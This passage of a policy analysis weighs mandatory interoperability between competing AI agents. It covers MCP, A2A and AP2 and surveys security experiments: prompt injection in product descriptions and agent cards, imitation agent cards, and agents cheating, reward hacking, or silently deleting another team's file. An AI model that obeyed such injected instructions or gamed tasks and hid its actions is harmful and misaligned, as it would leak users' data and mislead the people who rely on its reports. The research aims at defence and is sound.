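| All others | 38 | DeepSeek and Kimi, among others |

Four companies account for three quarters of the refusals. Others came from two large banks, China's three main telecom operators and a maker of home security cameras. Developers can still refuse at any time, and ByteDance updates the list every Wednesday. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the dispute.

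Unlike the Commission's Android decision, the protocol gives developers a veto over screen automation. It also lets them make finer distinctions than Amazon's ban does. For example, B could let an assistant search for rooms but not pay for them. Yicai Global's report does not show how many developers used this option.

### Companies that let agents in by agreement

Nubia, a much smaller phone maker than Apple or Samsung, gave ByteDance deep access to its phones, though it had no legal duty to. ByteDance designed how the assistant works, and Nubia developed and manufactured the hardware. Nubia's decision fits Crawford and colleagues' argument that a monopolist is the least likely to offer interoperability voluntarily. Nubia has little market power to protect, and a well-known assistant could help it sell phones.

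Retailers have let AI agents in on terms that preserve the retailers' role in the sale. When OpenAI began letting American users buy from Etsy sellers inside ChatGPT in September 2025, the seller still handled payment, the order and returns, and OpenAI earned a fee on each purchase. Walmart announced its own agreement with OpenAI the following month. An agent without an agreement offers a retailer none of these terms, even though it may bring the same customer.

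Payment companies have a reason to cooperate with agents because they earn money on a purchase whether a person or an agent makes it. In April 2025, Visa announced a programme with OpenAI, Anthropic, Perplexity and others that replaces a customer's card number with a digital token, so the agent never needs the number. The customer can also limit how the agent spends. A similar arrangement for logins would address much of Amazon's complaint about stored credentials.

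These agreements show that some companies will admit outside agents when they can negotiate the terms, but they are weak evidence of how companies would treat small agent providers. Etsy and Visa had good reasons to deal with OpenAI, which has hundreds of millions of users. An unknown start-up might wait longer for an answer or not get one.

Platforms can also withdraw voluntary access. WhatsApp's business terms did not restrict general AI assistants until October 2025, and companies built products on that basis. CERRE warns of a similar pattern, in which model owners open access early and restrict it later.

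### Which motives the evidence supports

Security is a real concern in all these disputes, though the evidence for it varies. Amazon argued in court that Comet put its customers at risk, and its expert gave some support for this. Perplexity answered that the expert could not fully reproduce the risks and said it had fixed them. Only one of the expert's examples involved a shopping website, and that website was not Amazon. Smith called the security argument weak, but he was deciding whether Amazon needed an emergency order, and more evidence could emerge at trial.

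The Chinese banks provide better, though indirect, evidence for a security motive. A bank that doesn't sell a general assistant has no such product to protect from Doubao, and it may have to deal with the consequences if an agent sends money to the wrong person. Tencent and Alibaba have both their own assistants and payment services to protect, so the same reasoning doesn't apply to them. Yicai Global notes that the list includes no reasons for any refusal.

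Meta made the main argument about load, claiming that technical pressures justified the ban. The Commission rejected it, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. A fee is a normal way to control heavy traffic, but Meta later offered a free month, so it probably did not face a serious risk of overload.

Perplexity's claim that Amazon is protecting its advertising is plausible. A person searching for headphones sees sponsored products before she chooses, whereas an agent told to find the cheapest pair may ignore them. Amazon objects that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages and says customers may see products that don't suit them as a result, but personalisation also helps Amazon sell more. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) places the block within a wider fight over who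 controls the customer relationship. No public evidence shows how much advertising revenue Amazon expected to lose, or that this loss drove its decision.

The evidence that a platform was protecting its own agent is strongest for WhatsApp. Meta's ban removed every rival general assistant but left Meta AI in place, and the fee that followed burdened only the rivals. Amazon also launched its own agents in 2025. These facts show that each company stood to gain from excluding others, but they do not prove that it excluded them for that reason. Internal documents could settle the question, and the Commission is better placed than outside observers to obtain them.

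### How far the cases support a horizontal mandate

These disputes show that platforms exclude agents from large providers as well as start-ups, but not how common exclusion is. Journalists report a block by Amazon because Amazon is famous, and companies announce agreements because they want publicity. A small hotel site that blocks or tolerates agents without saying so appears in neither news reports nor company announcements. ByteDance's list can't be used to calculate a rate either, because there is no matching figure for apps that accepted. Its opt-out rule treats a developer that has never heard of the protocol the same as one that welcomes the assistant.

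A useful survey would send several agents to a random sample of shops, banks and travel sites and record how far each one got. It should distinguish deliberate blocks from ordinary failures, since an agent may be unable to use a badly designed page. It should also include agents from small providers, because a site that has an agreement with OpenAI may still block agents from other providers.

A horizontal mandate also might not remedy the exclusions that did occur. It would not have helped Poke.com, which needed WhatsApp to reach its users. It might have helped Perplexity, but only if it covered orders and payment as well as product searches.

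The refusals by DeepSeek and Kimi come closest to the horizontal case, because both companies declined to let a competitor's agent operate their AI assistants. A duty to interoperate could override such refusals, but the benefit to users is less clear, since they can open either app themselves and may have little need for one assistant to query another. By contrast, the banks' customers might gain a lot from an agent that could pay bills, but a mandate broad enough to include banks would also override refusals that may be protecting those customers' money.

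## What the agent protocols standardise and what they leave open

A company that wants to admit outside agents needs a way to recognise them, limit what they may do and record what they did. Three published protocols cover parts of these needs. MCP connects an agent to tools and data, A2A connects it to other agents, and the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records what a user has authorised an agent to buy. All three are voluntary. A regulator drafting a horizontal mandate would probably start from them, and would have to decide which of their optional safeguards to make compulsory.

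### How an agent reaches its tools through MCP

In the Lisbon booking, A's assistant can look up the conference dates through MCP. The app that runs the assistant contains an MCP client, and the calendar company runs an MCP server that offers functions such as "list events". The client gives the language model a description of each function, sends the server any request the model makes, and returns the answer to the model. The calendar company can therefore serve many assistants without building a separate connection for each.

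If the calendar is private, the server rejects the first request and directs the client to a page where the user can log in. She approves access in her browser, and the client receives a token, a digital pass with specific permissions. A token that lets the assistant read events may not let it add them. When the assistant later tries to enter the hotel booking, the server can identify the missing permission, and the client can prompt her to grant it.

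Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional, so a server that admits anyone still complies with MCP. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), a server that does use authorization must reject a token issued for a different server and must never forward the token it receives to another service. A dishonest hotel site that obtained the user's calendar token therefore could not use it to log in to her bank.

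### The Lisbon booking through A2A

B's travel agent is harder to work with than a calendar because it makes its own decisions, may ask questions and may take hours to finish. A2A is meant for exchanges with agents like this.

The assistant first fetches B's agent card from a standard address on B's website. The card lists B's skills, such as finding and booking rooms, and the addresses where other agents can send requests. It can also list the login methods B accepts. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, the provider's name is optional, so a card can be valid without identifying the company behind the agent.

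Next, the assistant authenticates using one of the listed login methods. A2A does not specify how the assistant gets the credential. A may have registered with B in advance, or the user may log in to her own account with B. If B declines to register A, the exchange ends here, and B has not broken any of the protocol's rules.

The assistant then requests a room in Lisbon for three nights from 12 May, at no more than €150 a night. It can send this request as text, structured data or both. B's agent can answer a simple question immediately. For longer work, it opens a task with an identification number and a status such as "working".

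If B's agent needs to know whether the user wants breakfast, it changes the task's status to "input required" and asks. The assistant answers under the same task number. B's agent can also stop at "authorisation required", for example before it reserves a room that the user cannot cancel. The assistant may then ask the user. Any resulting credential should go to B through a separate secure channel, because every agent in the chain could see a credential sent through the conversation.

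Finally, B's agent returns the three rooms and marks the task completed. A completed task accepts no further messages, so the assistant has to open a new task to book a room. It can give both tasks the same label to show that they belong together.

Neither company sees how the other's agent reached its decisions, so competitors can work together without exposing their models, tools or instructions. But if the assistant asks for 12 May and B books 19 May, the messages may show where the date changed without showing why.

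### How AP2 records what the user authorised

AP2's "mandates" are signed statements of a user's instructions that other companies' computers can verify. They are unrelated to interoperability mandates. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* links two of them, one for what the agent is buying and one for the payment. Each has a matching receipt that the parties can use as evidence in a dispute.

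Under AP2, a user who is present can sign the purchase herself. If she is away, the assistant can sign with its own digital key, provided she has signed a statement authorising that key, according to *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained* by the payments company Eco. AP2 can run as an extension of A2A and works with UCP, a shopping protocol for agents. According to UCP's description, each side benefits because the price and terms cannot change partway through the purchase, and the payment authorisation applies only to a particular state of the shopping cart.

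Suppose B offers a room at €420 for the stay and the user approves it. If someone then raises the total to €600, the new cart no longer matches her authorisation, and payment company C has a reason to refuse the payment. European banks must tie a customer's approval of a remote payment to a specific amount and payee. AP2 also ties the approval to what is being bought, but no law requires this.

A valid signature does not prove that the assistant understood her. If she authorised any three nights in May and the assistant misread her calendar, it could book the wrong week and the signatures would still be valid. AP2 also does nothing to keep her passport number private. According to Eco, it doesn't establish who the agent is either, which is left to a separate Visa protocol.

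### Which safeguards are compulsory

Technical specifications use "must", "should" and "may" as defined terms. "Must" marks a requirement, and "should" marks a recommendation that a developer can ignore for a good reason. The table below applies this distinction to the current rules. Its MCP column covers only the authorisation documents, which determine who is allowed to send a request.

| Safeguard | MCP authorisation rules, July 2026 | A2A version 1.0 |
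|---|---|---|
| Identity | Optional: a server may work without logins | Login required if the agent's card lists a method; listing one and signing the card are optional |
| Permission limits | Recommended: clients should request only what they need | Check required on every request, but each agent sets its own limits |
| Credential lifetime | Short-lived tokens recommended, with no fixed maximum | Periodic replacement recommended, with no fixed interval |
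| Incoming text | Absent | Validation and sanitising required, with no method for prompt injection |
| Logging | Absent | Recommended for security events and sensitive operations |
| Revocation | Absent, though some renewable tokens must change with use | Recommended for credentials; using a revoked key to verify a card is forbidden |

The strictest rule in the A2A column is to sanitise incoming text to prevent injection attacks. It is probably also the hardest to follow, because developers know how to do this for a database but, as David C explained, not for a language model. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) notes that A2A's guide to extensions tells developers to treat data from outside parties as untrusted. That is sound advice, but labelling text as untrusted doesn't stop a model from following instructions in it.

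Permission limits are more promising. AGNTCY, an open-source project for connecting agents, points out that a card can set separate login requirements for each skill. B could let almost any assistant search for rooms but demand much stronger proof from one that wants to book. Companies can already choose to use the protocol to make the distinction that European banking law makes between reading an account and moving money.

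The weak rules on logging could hurt a user who has a complaint. Task numbers help A and B match their records of the Lisbon booking, but only if both companies kept those records, and A2A sets no minimum period for keeping them. AP2's receipts would help with the payment but would not show which hotel description misled the assistant. Keeping every message would make the cause easier to find but leave more copies of the user's personal data. Under A2A, developers should keep that data out of logs unless they need it and protect it.

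Revocation is hard to guarantee once work has begun. If the user changes her mind, A can withdraw the assistant's credentials and ask B to cancel the task. Under A2A, cancellation may fail, for instance because B's agent has already finished. A law could require B to stop as soon as it receives the request, but a hotel that has taken a non-refundable booking may still expect payment.

Even the compulsory rules bind only people who choose to follow the specification. If a developer ignores a "must" in A2A, some other agents may be unable to connect, or the developer may notice no difference, whereas a bank that ignores the EU's payment rules has to answer to a supervisor.

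### What optional rules did to MCP software

Most developers implement a protocol using a software development kit (SDK), a package of ready-made code, so their software inherits any gaps in the kit. In *Compatibility at a Cost*, Yang, Bai and Lu (2026) checked the ten official MCP SDKs, each for a different programming language, against the protocol's June 2025 version.

Yang and colleagues counted 275 rules in MCP. Of these, 59 (21.5%) applied unconditionally, 78 applied only in certain circumstances, and 138 were recommendations or options. They attribute the small share of unconditional rules to MCP's aim of working with every kind of agent. For example, a server whose tools never change has no use for a rule about announcing changes, so the rule has to be optional. But a developer can then leave support for it out of a software development kit that thousands of servers depend on.

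To find such omissions, the researchers converted each kit's code into a common format that recorded which functions ran under which conditions. They then used a language model to check the relevant code for each rule. The 2,750 checks cost $542 and flagged 1,270 possible omissions. Human reviewers examined 400 of the model's results and found that about 86% of the flagged omissions were real, though only 65% were for the Python kit.

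A second step, also based on a language model, classed 1,265 of the 1,270 omissions as potentially exploitable. That number deserves little weight because a filter that passes 99.6% of cases barely separates security flaws from harmless gaps. The human review checked only whether rules were missing, not whether an attacker could exploit the omissions. The responses from MCP's maintainers are better evidence. Yang and colleagues submitted 26 reports, and the maintainers acknowledged 20, five of them as high priority. Most of the reports concerned the Python kit, so they are weaker evidence about the other nine kits.

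In one confirmed flaw, the Python client checked that a login token existed and had not expired, but not that it came from the login service of the server it was contacting. It could therefore send one company's token to another company.

Their main example is less convincing. MCP recommends that a server notify the client when its tools change. The TypeScript kit did this automatically and the Python kit did not, so a malicious server could add an instruction to a tool's description without the client noticing. But whoever runs a malicious server can switch the notification off, so a complete Python kit would do little against this attacker, though it would help honest servers keep their clients informed.

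Yang and colleagues blame optional rules for most of the omissions, and in absolute numbers they are right. Their own data looks different as a rate:

| Type of rule | Rules | Checks across ten kits | Flagged as missing | Share missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional requirement | 59 | 590 | 275 | 47% |
| Conditional or optional | 216 | 2,160 | 995 | 46% |

The paper gives 1,015 for the last count, but its figures for the individual kits add up to 995. Developers appear to have skipped unconditional requirements about as often as other rules. Most omissions involve optional rules because most of the rules are optional. The token flaw also violated a "must not" rule. If these figures are roughly right, changing "should" to "must" would achieve little unless somebody tested the software. MCP's maintainers were already planning such tests and invited Yang and colleagues to contribute.

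MCP has changed twice since the version studied, so the counts don't describe today's kits. The July 2026 revision, for example, forbids clients from reusing stored credentials with a different login service, according to the changelog in Model Context Protocol (2026).

### Who controls the protocols

Anthropic wrote MCP and Google wrote A2A, but both protocols now formally belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, launched in December 2025 by the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. MCP was one of the new foundation's first projects. A2A moved there from elsewhere in the Linux Foundation on 17 August 2026, as Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) announced.

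The Agentic AI Foundation's top-tier founding members were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to DBTA's *The Linux Foundation Announces the Formation of the Agentic AI Foundation*. By August 2026 the foundation had 247 member organisations, with Alibaba, Visa and Wells Fargo among the newest, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026).

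Shared control gives a small provider some protection, since Google can no longer change A2A on its own to suit Gemini. Companies that can pay many engineers to work on a standard still have an advantage, a concern Crawford and colleagues had about other industries.

The protocols are still changing quickly. MCP's July 2026 version removed the opening handshake and the sessions that earlier versions relied on, because developers wanted servers that could handle more traffic. The project promises at least twelve months' notice before it removes a feature it has marked as outdated (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A2A's version 1.0 also broke compatibility with older software in places. A law passed in 2025 that prescribed MCP's exact messages would have required a design that MCP's own engineers replaced a year later. This supports the objection that a mandate could fix a standard too early,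 at least for mandates that specify the messages.

### Official standards work

Public bodies working on agents have so far mostly encouraged voluntary standards. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative supports industry-led standards, open protocols and research on agents' security and identity. The institute isn't a regulator, so companies can ignore its guidance, though government buyers could write it into their contracts.

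Anyone can submit a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the internet's basic standards. A draft by Stone addresses a gap in AP2, which allows a payment to wait for confirmation of delivery but does not define what counts as confirmation. For a hotel booking, it might be the guest's check-in. The draft is an individual proposal that no IETF working group has adopted.

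The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, hosts a community group on agent protocols. Community groups can publish specifications, but these are not W3C standards. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body known for login standards, is reportedly building on the payments protocol AP2. The source, agentpaymentsprotocol.eu (2026), is a website without named authors.

The European bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the EU's AI Act. These standards cover areas such as risk management and record-keeping in high-risk systems, and are not meant to connect competing agents. However, once the Commission has accepted one, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement, an effect that the other bodies' standards lack. A future law on agents could use the same mechanism, setting the duty itself and leaving engineers to keep the technical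 details up to date.

### How widely companies use the protocols

MCP's main kits receive close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the release announcement. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put the figure at more than 400 million, four times the number at the start of the year. These figures show strong growth among developers but overstate the number of users, because automated systems may download the same kit every time they rebuild a program. Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, has a more direct measure. It reported that agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries on its service each month.

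The foundation counts more than 150 organisations as supporters of A2A, though support can mean anything from a press release to daily use. It also reports working systems in supply chains, financial services and mobile platforms. Specification.website, which publishes guidance for website owners, describes adoption as early but accelerating and still treats A2A as optional.

None of these figures measures how often agents from competing providers work together. A company that uses A2A to connect its own sales and billing agents counts as a user, but its experience has little bearing on a horizontal mandate. The useful figure would be the share of requests from outside providers that companies accept, but nobody seems to publish it.

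### The case for minimal standards

Sharma and colleagues want companies to agree on much less than A2A prescribes. They compared eight agent protocols and found that none worked with the others. They attribute the web's success to a few simple rules that people extended later, and contrast the web with OSI, an elaborate set of network standards that lost to the simpler rules behind today's internet.

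The Web of Agents proposal has four parts. Agents would exchange messages over HTTP, the protocol browsers use. Each agent would publish a document explaining how to work with it. Agents would remember a conversation through ordinary web sessions and keep longer-term records in databases. They would find each other through web addresses and search engines built for agents.

The second part is the most original. Older agent systems needed rigid formats, but a language model can read instructions in plain English and request clarification. B could describe its service in a page of text and change its software whenever it liked. This answers much of the worry about freezing a standard too early. But A's assistant would have to read a free-form document written by another company, which could contain a prompt injection. Plain English is also a poor basis for a payment if the two sides disagree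 about whether €150 includes tax. Sharma and colleagues accept that agents may need structured formats where precision matters, and in a booking it matters for most of the steps that cost money.

A search engine for agents would help small, little-known providers. Its operator would also be able to rank them, so the steering problem could move from A's assistant to that operator.

Sharma and colleagues warn that if protocols are left to compete, the winner may not be open. Competition among messaging apps produced a set of closed networks. The comparison is a fair warning, but agent protocols have developed differently so far. IBM's protocol has merged into A2A, and A2A and MCP now share a foundation. AGNTCY has adapted its software to work with both, according to The Letter Two's *Linux Foundation Takes Charge of AGNTCY to Build the Open Internet* (2025). The technical fragmentation they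 feared seems to be shrinking without a law.

### Whether voluntary convergence is enough

This convergence is the best argument against a mandate. If competitors already write common protocols together, a regulator might add only delay and paperwork. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) suggests that having A2A and MCP under the same organisation could leave companies freer to choose AI providers by cost and performance. This is probably right for a business that buys agents for its own use, because it decides which systems to connect, and common protocols make it cheaper to replace one of them.

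A's user is in a weaker position, because she needs B's consent as well. A2A leaves B many ways to withhold it. B can refuse to issue a credential, or mark A's task as "rejected", which is one of the protocol's standard statuses. It can require an extension that A's assistant doesn't support. It can also show different skills to different clients once they have logged in, and set different speed limits for different tiers of user. Each of these options has legitimate uses. A hotel chain may want to offer corporate rates only to corporate customers. But they would also let B favour its own assistant while complying fully with A2A.

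Members of the foundation commit to developing a protocol but remain free to choose their partners, so a company can consistently support the protocol and reject particular agents. Amazon's cloud division helped found the foundation alongside Google and OpenAI, while Amazon's store reportedly plans to block both companies' agents. Alibaba is also a member, and many of its apps have blocked ByteDance's phone assistant.

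The agents in these examples operated websites and apps as a person would, without an A2A connection, which limits what the examples can show. A protocol with reliable identification could address Amazon's complaint about unidentified agents and lead some companies to admit agents they now block. It would also make it easier to block agents selectively. A shop that can't tell agents apart has to block or tolerate most of them together. If it could check signed identities, it could admit OpenAI's agent and turn away a start-up's.

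## What security experiments on connected agents have found

A signed identity would let B verify which company's agent is asking for a room, but not predict what that agent will do once B lets it in. Researchers have studied this by connecting agents in test systems and either attacking them or giving them work. Most of the attacks succeeded, usually against demonstration software with few protections. In several experiments without an attacker, groups of agents did worse than a single agent.

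### Six attacks on A2A's sample software

Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *A2ASecBench*, ran a broad security test of A2A. They took the protocol's official sample software and adapted it to travel, healthcare and finance. A host agent received the user's request and passed work to three remote agents over A2A. All of them ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. In the terms of the Lisbon booking, the six attacks look like this:

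| Attack | What the attacker does | Main victim | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation agent card | Publishes a card that closely resembles B's | A's user | 82–83% |
| Hidden functions | Lists harmless skills and conceals others | A's user | 100% |
| Unanswered tasks | Opens many tasks and never answers B's questions | B | 100% |
| Circular tasks | Gets agents to keep sending work back to each other | A and B | 100% |
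| Request for internal data | Gives B's agent a file address inside B's own network | B | 100% |
| Hidden code | Returns a document with code that a browser might execute | A's user | 100% |

Not all of these success rates measure harm. Li and colleagues counted the hidden-code attack as successful when a document with a harmless marker reached the client agent, whether or not a browser would have run anything. They counted the hidden-function attack as successful when the system failed to detect the functions, but this attack also lowered performance on ordinary tasks. With one agent with hidden functions in the system, the score fell from 0.853 to 0.682 in travel and from 0.872 to 0.595 in healthcare.

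In the imitation test, a model had to pick the one genuine card out of 11. Five models failed about 82% of the time on average, only slightly better than the 91% expected from random guessing. A person might struggle too, because a false card can copy almost everything in a real one. A signature would help far more than a better model, but A2A leaves signing optional.

The sample software exists to show developers how the protocol works, and a bank would add protections before using it. Some of the attacks also have well-known fixes in ordinary code. B can limit how many unanswered tasks each client may have, stop a task that has looped too many times, and block its agent from opening internal addresses on a stranger's behalf. A mandate could require these measures even while prompt injection remains unsolved.

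Another protocol would probably have had the same problem. Li and colleagues tried all six attacks on a competing protocol, ANP, and succeeded 98–100% of the time. The three attacks they could adapt to LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, always worked.

### Hostile text in product descriptions and agent cards

AP2 protects a purchase with signed statements of what the user approved. *Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta, 2026) tested whether an attacker could influence the purchase before anyone signs. The researchers built a shopping system with four agents, again on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes ten times under each condition. Without an attack, it ranked the shoes by relevance. When a merchant hid an instruction in a product description, that product came first in all ten trials, even though every signature was still valid. In six of those trials,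 the ranking clearly contradicted the user's wishes.

In a second attack, a malicious user tried to make the system reveal another customer's data. This worked in two of ten trials, and in three others the system made a partial attempt. Because the samples were so small, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 69% to 100% for the ranking attack and about 3% to 56% for the data attack. The data attack depended on a poor design, in which the language model helped decide whose data to fetch. It would have failed if ordinary code had released only the logged-in customer's records.

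Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* demonstrates an attack on a hotel booking much like the Lisbon one. A host agent collected the agent cards of remote agents in advance and gave all of them to its language model when a user asked for a room. One card's description contained a hostile instruction, and the model sent the user's name, travel details and payment card details to the attacker's address. It then continued with the booking, so the user might have noticed nothing. Keysight sells software that simulates this attack. Its demonstration shows that the attack is possible, but it doesn't include a success rate or name the model.

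Because the model read every card, the attacker only needed to be listed in the catalogue and didn't have to win the booking. A rule requiring A to consider every outside service could therefore expose A's users to companies they never choose. A could reduce the danger by using ordinary code to extract the price, location and skills from each card, and by keeping the free text away from any model that can access payment details.

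### Which risks come from connecting agents

Some of these attacks work without a second agent. A hostile product description on an ordinary web page can mislead A's assistant whether or not a law requires B to answer that assistant. In a contest run by the security company Gray Swan, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models with instructions hidden in outside material. Gray Swan's *Latest News* reported in March 2026 that none of the models "came out clean".

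The change could be larger for B. On a conventional booking website, the customer enters dates in a form and B's software treats them as data, so there is no language model to mislead. If a mandate led B to accept free-text requests through an agent, B would have a new weakness. B could keep most of the protection by accepting only dates, the number of guests and a maximum price in fixed fields, but the assistant could then ask for a quiet room away from the lift only if B had created a field for it.

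Other risks come from the connection itself, including imitation agent cards and circular tasks. The connection may also give hostile text more authority. In some of the experiments in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), the software delivered other agents' messages to the model as if they were user messages. A model that has learned to obey its user might follow such a message more readily than a sentence on a web page. A researcher could test this by putting the same hostile text in a web page, a user's message and another agent's message, and comparing the results. None of the experiments described here does this, so they can't show how much risk the agent channel adds.

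### How exposure grows with the number of counterparties

A counterparty is an outside agent that A's assistant deals with. Suppose each one has a probability p of compromising the assistant during a year, and what happens with one has no bearing on the others. The assistant gets through its dealings with one counterparty safely with probability 1 − p, and with all k of them with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one compromise is therefore

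1 − (1 − p)^k

With 100 counterparties that each carry a 0.5% risk, the assistant has a 39.4% chance of at least one compromise in a year.

| Risk per counterparty | 10 counterparties | 100 counterparties | 1,000 counterparties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% |
| 2% | 18.3% | 86.7% | Nearly 100% |

To keep the total at 5% with 100 counterparties, A would have to reduce the risk from each to about 0.05%, a tenth of the original figure.

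The 0.5% value for p is an assumption. The attack experiments can't provide a measured value because they show only how often an attack works once somebody tries it, and p also depends on how many counterparties try. If 1% of counterparties are hostile and half of those succeed, p is 0.5%. An honest hotel can also pass on hostile text without knowing it.

The assumption of independence is doubtful because all 100 counterparties deal with the same assistant, and the others can probably exploit any flaw that one of them can. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the assistant has a flaw that gives each counterparty a 5% chance of success, and that it is otherwise safe. The average risk per counterparty is still 0.5%, but the chance of at least one compromise falls from 39.4% to 9.9%. If the flaw exists, about five counterparties would succeed on average. The formula may therefore overstate the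 chance of any compromise and understate how many occur when there is one.

Counterparties may also share flaws. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) reports that 15–50% of attacks carry over from one model to others. An attacker who controls one travel agent's system therefore has a fair chance of taking over the next, and could then use both against A.

Even without an attacker, agents that receive the same information can make the same mistake together. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had to divide their requests well to complete eight jobs. Groups running on the model Sol completed an average of 5.12 jobs when all nine agents saw the same number in their instructions, and 7.25 when each saw a different number. The share of requests for option A was almost identical in both cases (160 and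 158 of 216). An average per agent, like p in the formula, can therefore stay the same while the group's outcome changes a lot.

Counterparties also differ in how dangerous they are. If 99 are harmless and one has a 50% chance of compromising the assistant, the average risk per company is again 0.5%, but the total risk is 50%. Excluding that one company would remove all the risk. The right to refuse the worst applicants could therefore matter more than the number of companies a mandate lets in.

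None of these experiments compares mandatory with voluntary connection. A test of the difference would use the same agents and the same share of hostile ones, and change only whether an agent may refuse to connect with another.

### Harm without an attacker

Agents can also cause harm while cooperating in good faith. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine on the same task, using five Anthropic models. In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but meeting both targets was impossible with the patients in the test.

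Faced with this choice, teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the test, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and only about 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, so a good result on one task did not reliably predict a good result on the other.

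Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility. A manager agent divided the software into eight parts, and each of the other agents tended to work only on its own part. Teams tested the complete system less often, noticed danger to patients less often and were less likely to fix it. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. The link was weaker in the news task.

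Something similar could happen in the Lisbon booking. A's assistant might check the price, B's agent the room, and payment company C the spending limit, while none of them checks that the guest will arrive in the right week. Agents from three companies would also lack the shared goal and manager that the agents in the experiment had.

Paliskara and colleagues came closer to that situation by giving each user a separate agent and a different request. They compared these agents with one coordinator that served everybody, using 77 scenarios that involved sharing a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a queue for software changes or a group order. In some group orders, several people booked lodging together and one made a special request, such as paying more than an even share so the others could pay less. Across all the group orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured the special request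 about twice as often as the separate agents did.

Other agents sent the request to the agent that completed the order or booking in 94–99% of cases, but that agent had it in view when it committed in only 47–67%. When the agent had the request in view, it honoured it 56–68% of the time, compared with 19–36% when it did not. Many bookings apparently went wrong because an agent paid before reading its messages.

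People who use different providers already have separate agents, and a mandate would decide whether those agents can communicate. Comparing agents that can exchange messages with agents that can't is therefore more relevant to a mandate than comparing separate agents with one coordinator. The results offer some support for connection. When the agents shared a computing budget, those that could exchange messages achieved 30% of the best possible result with Claude Opus 5 and 12% with Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 7% and 2% for those that couldn't.

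The clinic was an exception. All the agents there could read shared patient notes, and Claude Opus 5 agents that could also send messages did worse than those that couldn't (69.5% against 81.0%). Direct messages seem most useful when agents have no other way to learn what the others need.

### Careful agents among careless ones

Under a horizontal mandate, a provider with a well-behaved agent might have to deal with much less reliable ones. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaging each of 20 models' results across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports the extremes from the same test, 50.9% for Grok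 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case in which an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using and did not report it. Similarly, a booking assistant might hold twenty rooms while it compares prices, so that B can't sell them to anyone else.

If all three agents in the Lisbon booking cheated as rarely as GPT-6.2 Astra, and independently of each other, at least one would cheat in 2.4% of bookings. If the three ran on GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash, at least one would cheat in 66% of bookings, almost entirely because of Gemini 3.8 Flash. Rates in real bookings could be much lower than in Gray Swan's scenarios, but the least reliable agent would still contribute most to the risk.

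Careful agents may also lose business to careless ones. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an analytical framework for agents that work across organisations, argues that an agent told to conserve a shared resource soon loses out to counterparties that don't. It therefore calls for common controls instead of relying on each company's restraint. An assistant that holds one room at a time may lose offers to one that holds twenty, unless B sets the same limit for both.

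Cheating can also spread between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, about 80% of them on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade code written just to pass the test, but agents could report the fault instead. When agents worked alone, 7% broke the rule, compared with 94% of those that had seen an automatic check accept a teammate's cheat.

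Models differed sharply here too. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid cites another experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking may depend on the setting. A regulator that tested agents one at a time to certify them could miss this behaviour.

The finding applies only partly to agents of competing companies. Vaid's agents could read each other's code and see how the check had graded it, whereas A2A lets companies keep their agents' inner workings private. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The effect faded in some conditions, and on a second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The danger seems greatest where agents can see which methods have worked for others, as they might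 if a public ranking showed how the most successful booking agents got their results.

### What the defences achieved

Several of the experiments also tested ways to prevent the harm. Their metrics differ too much for a ranking, but some defences clearly worked better than others.

| Defence | What the test measured | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
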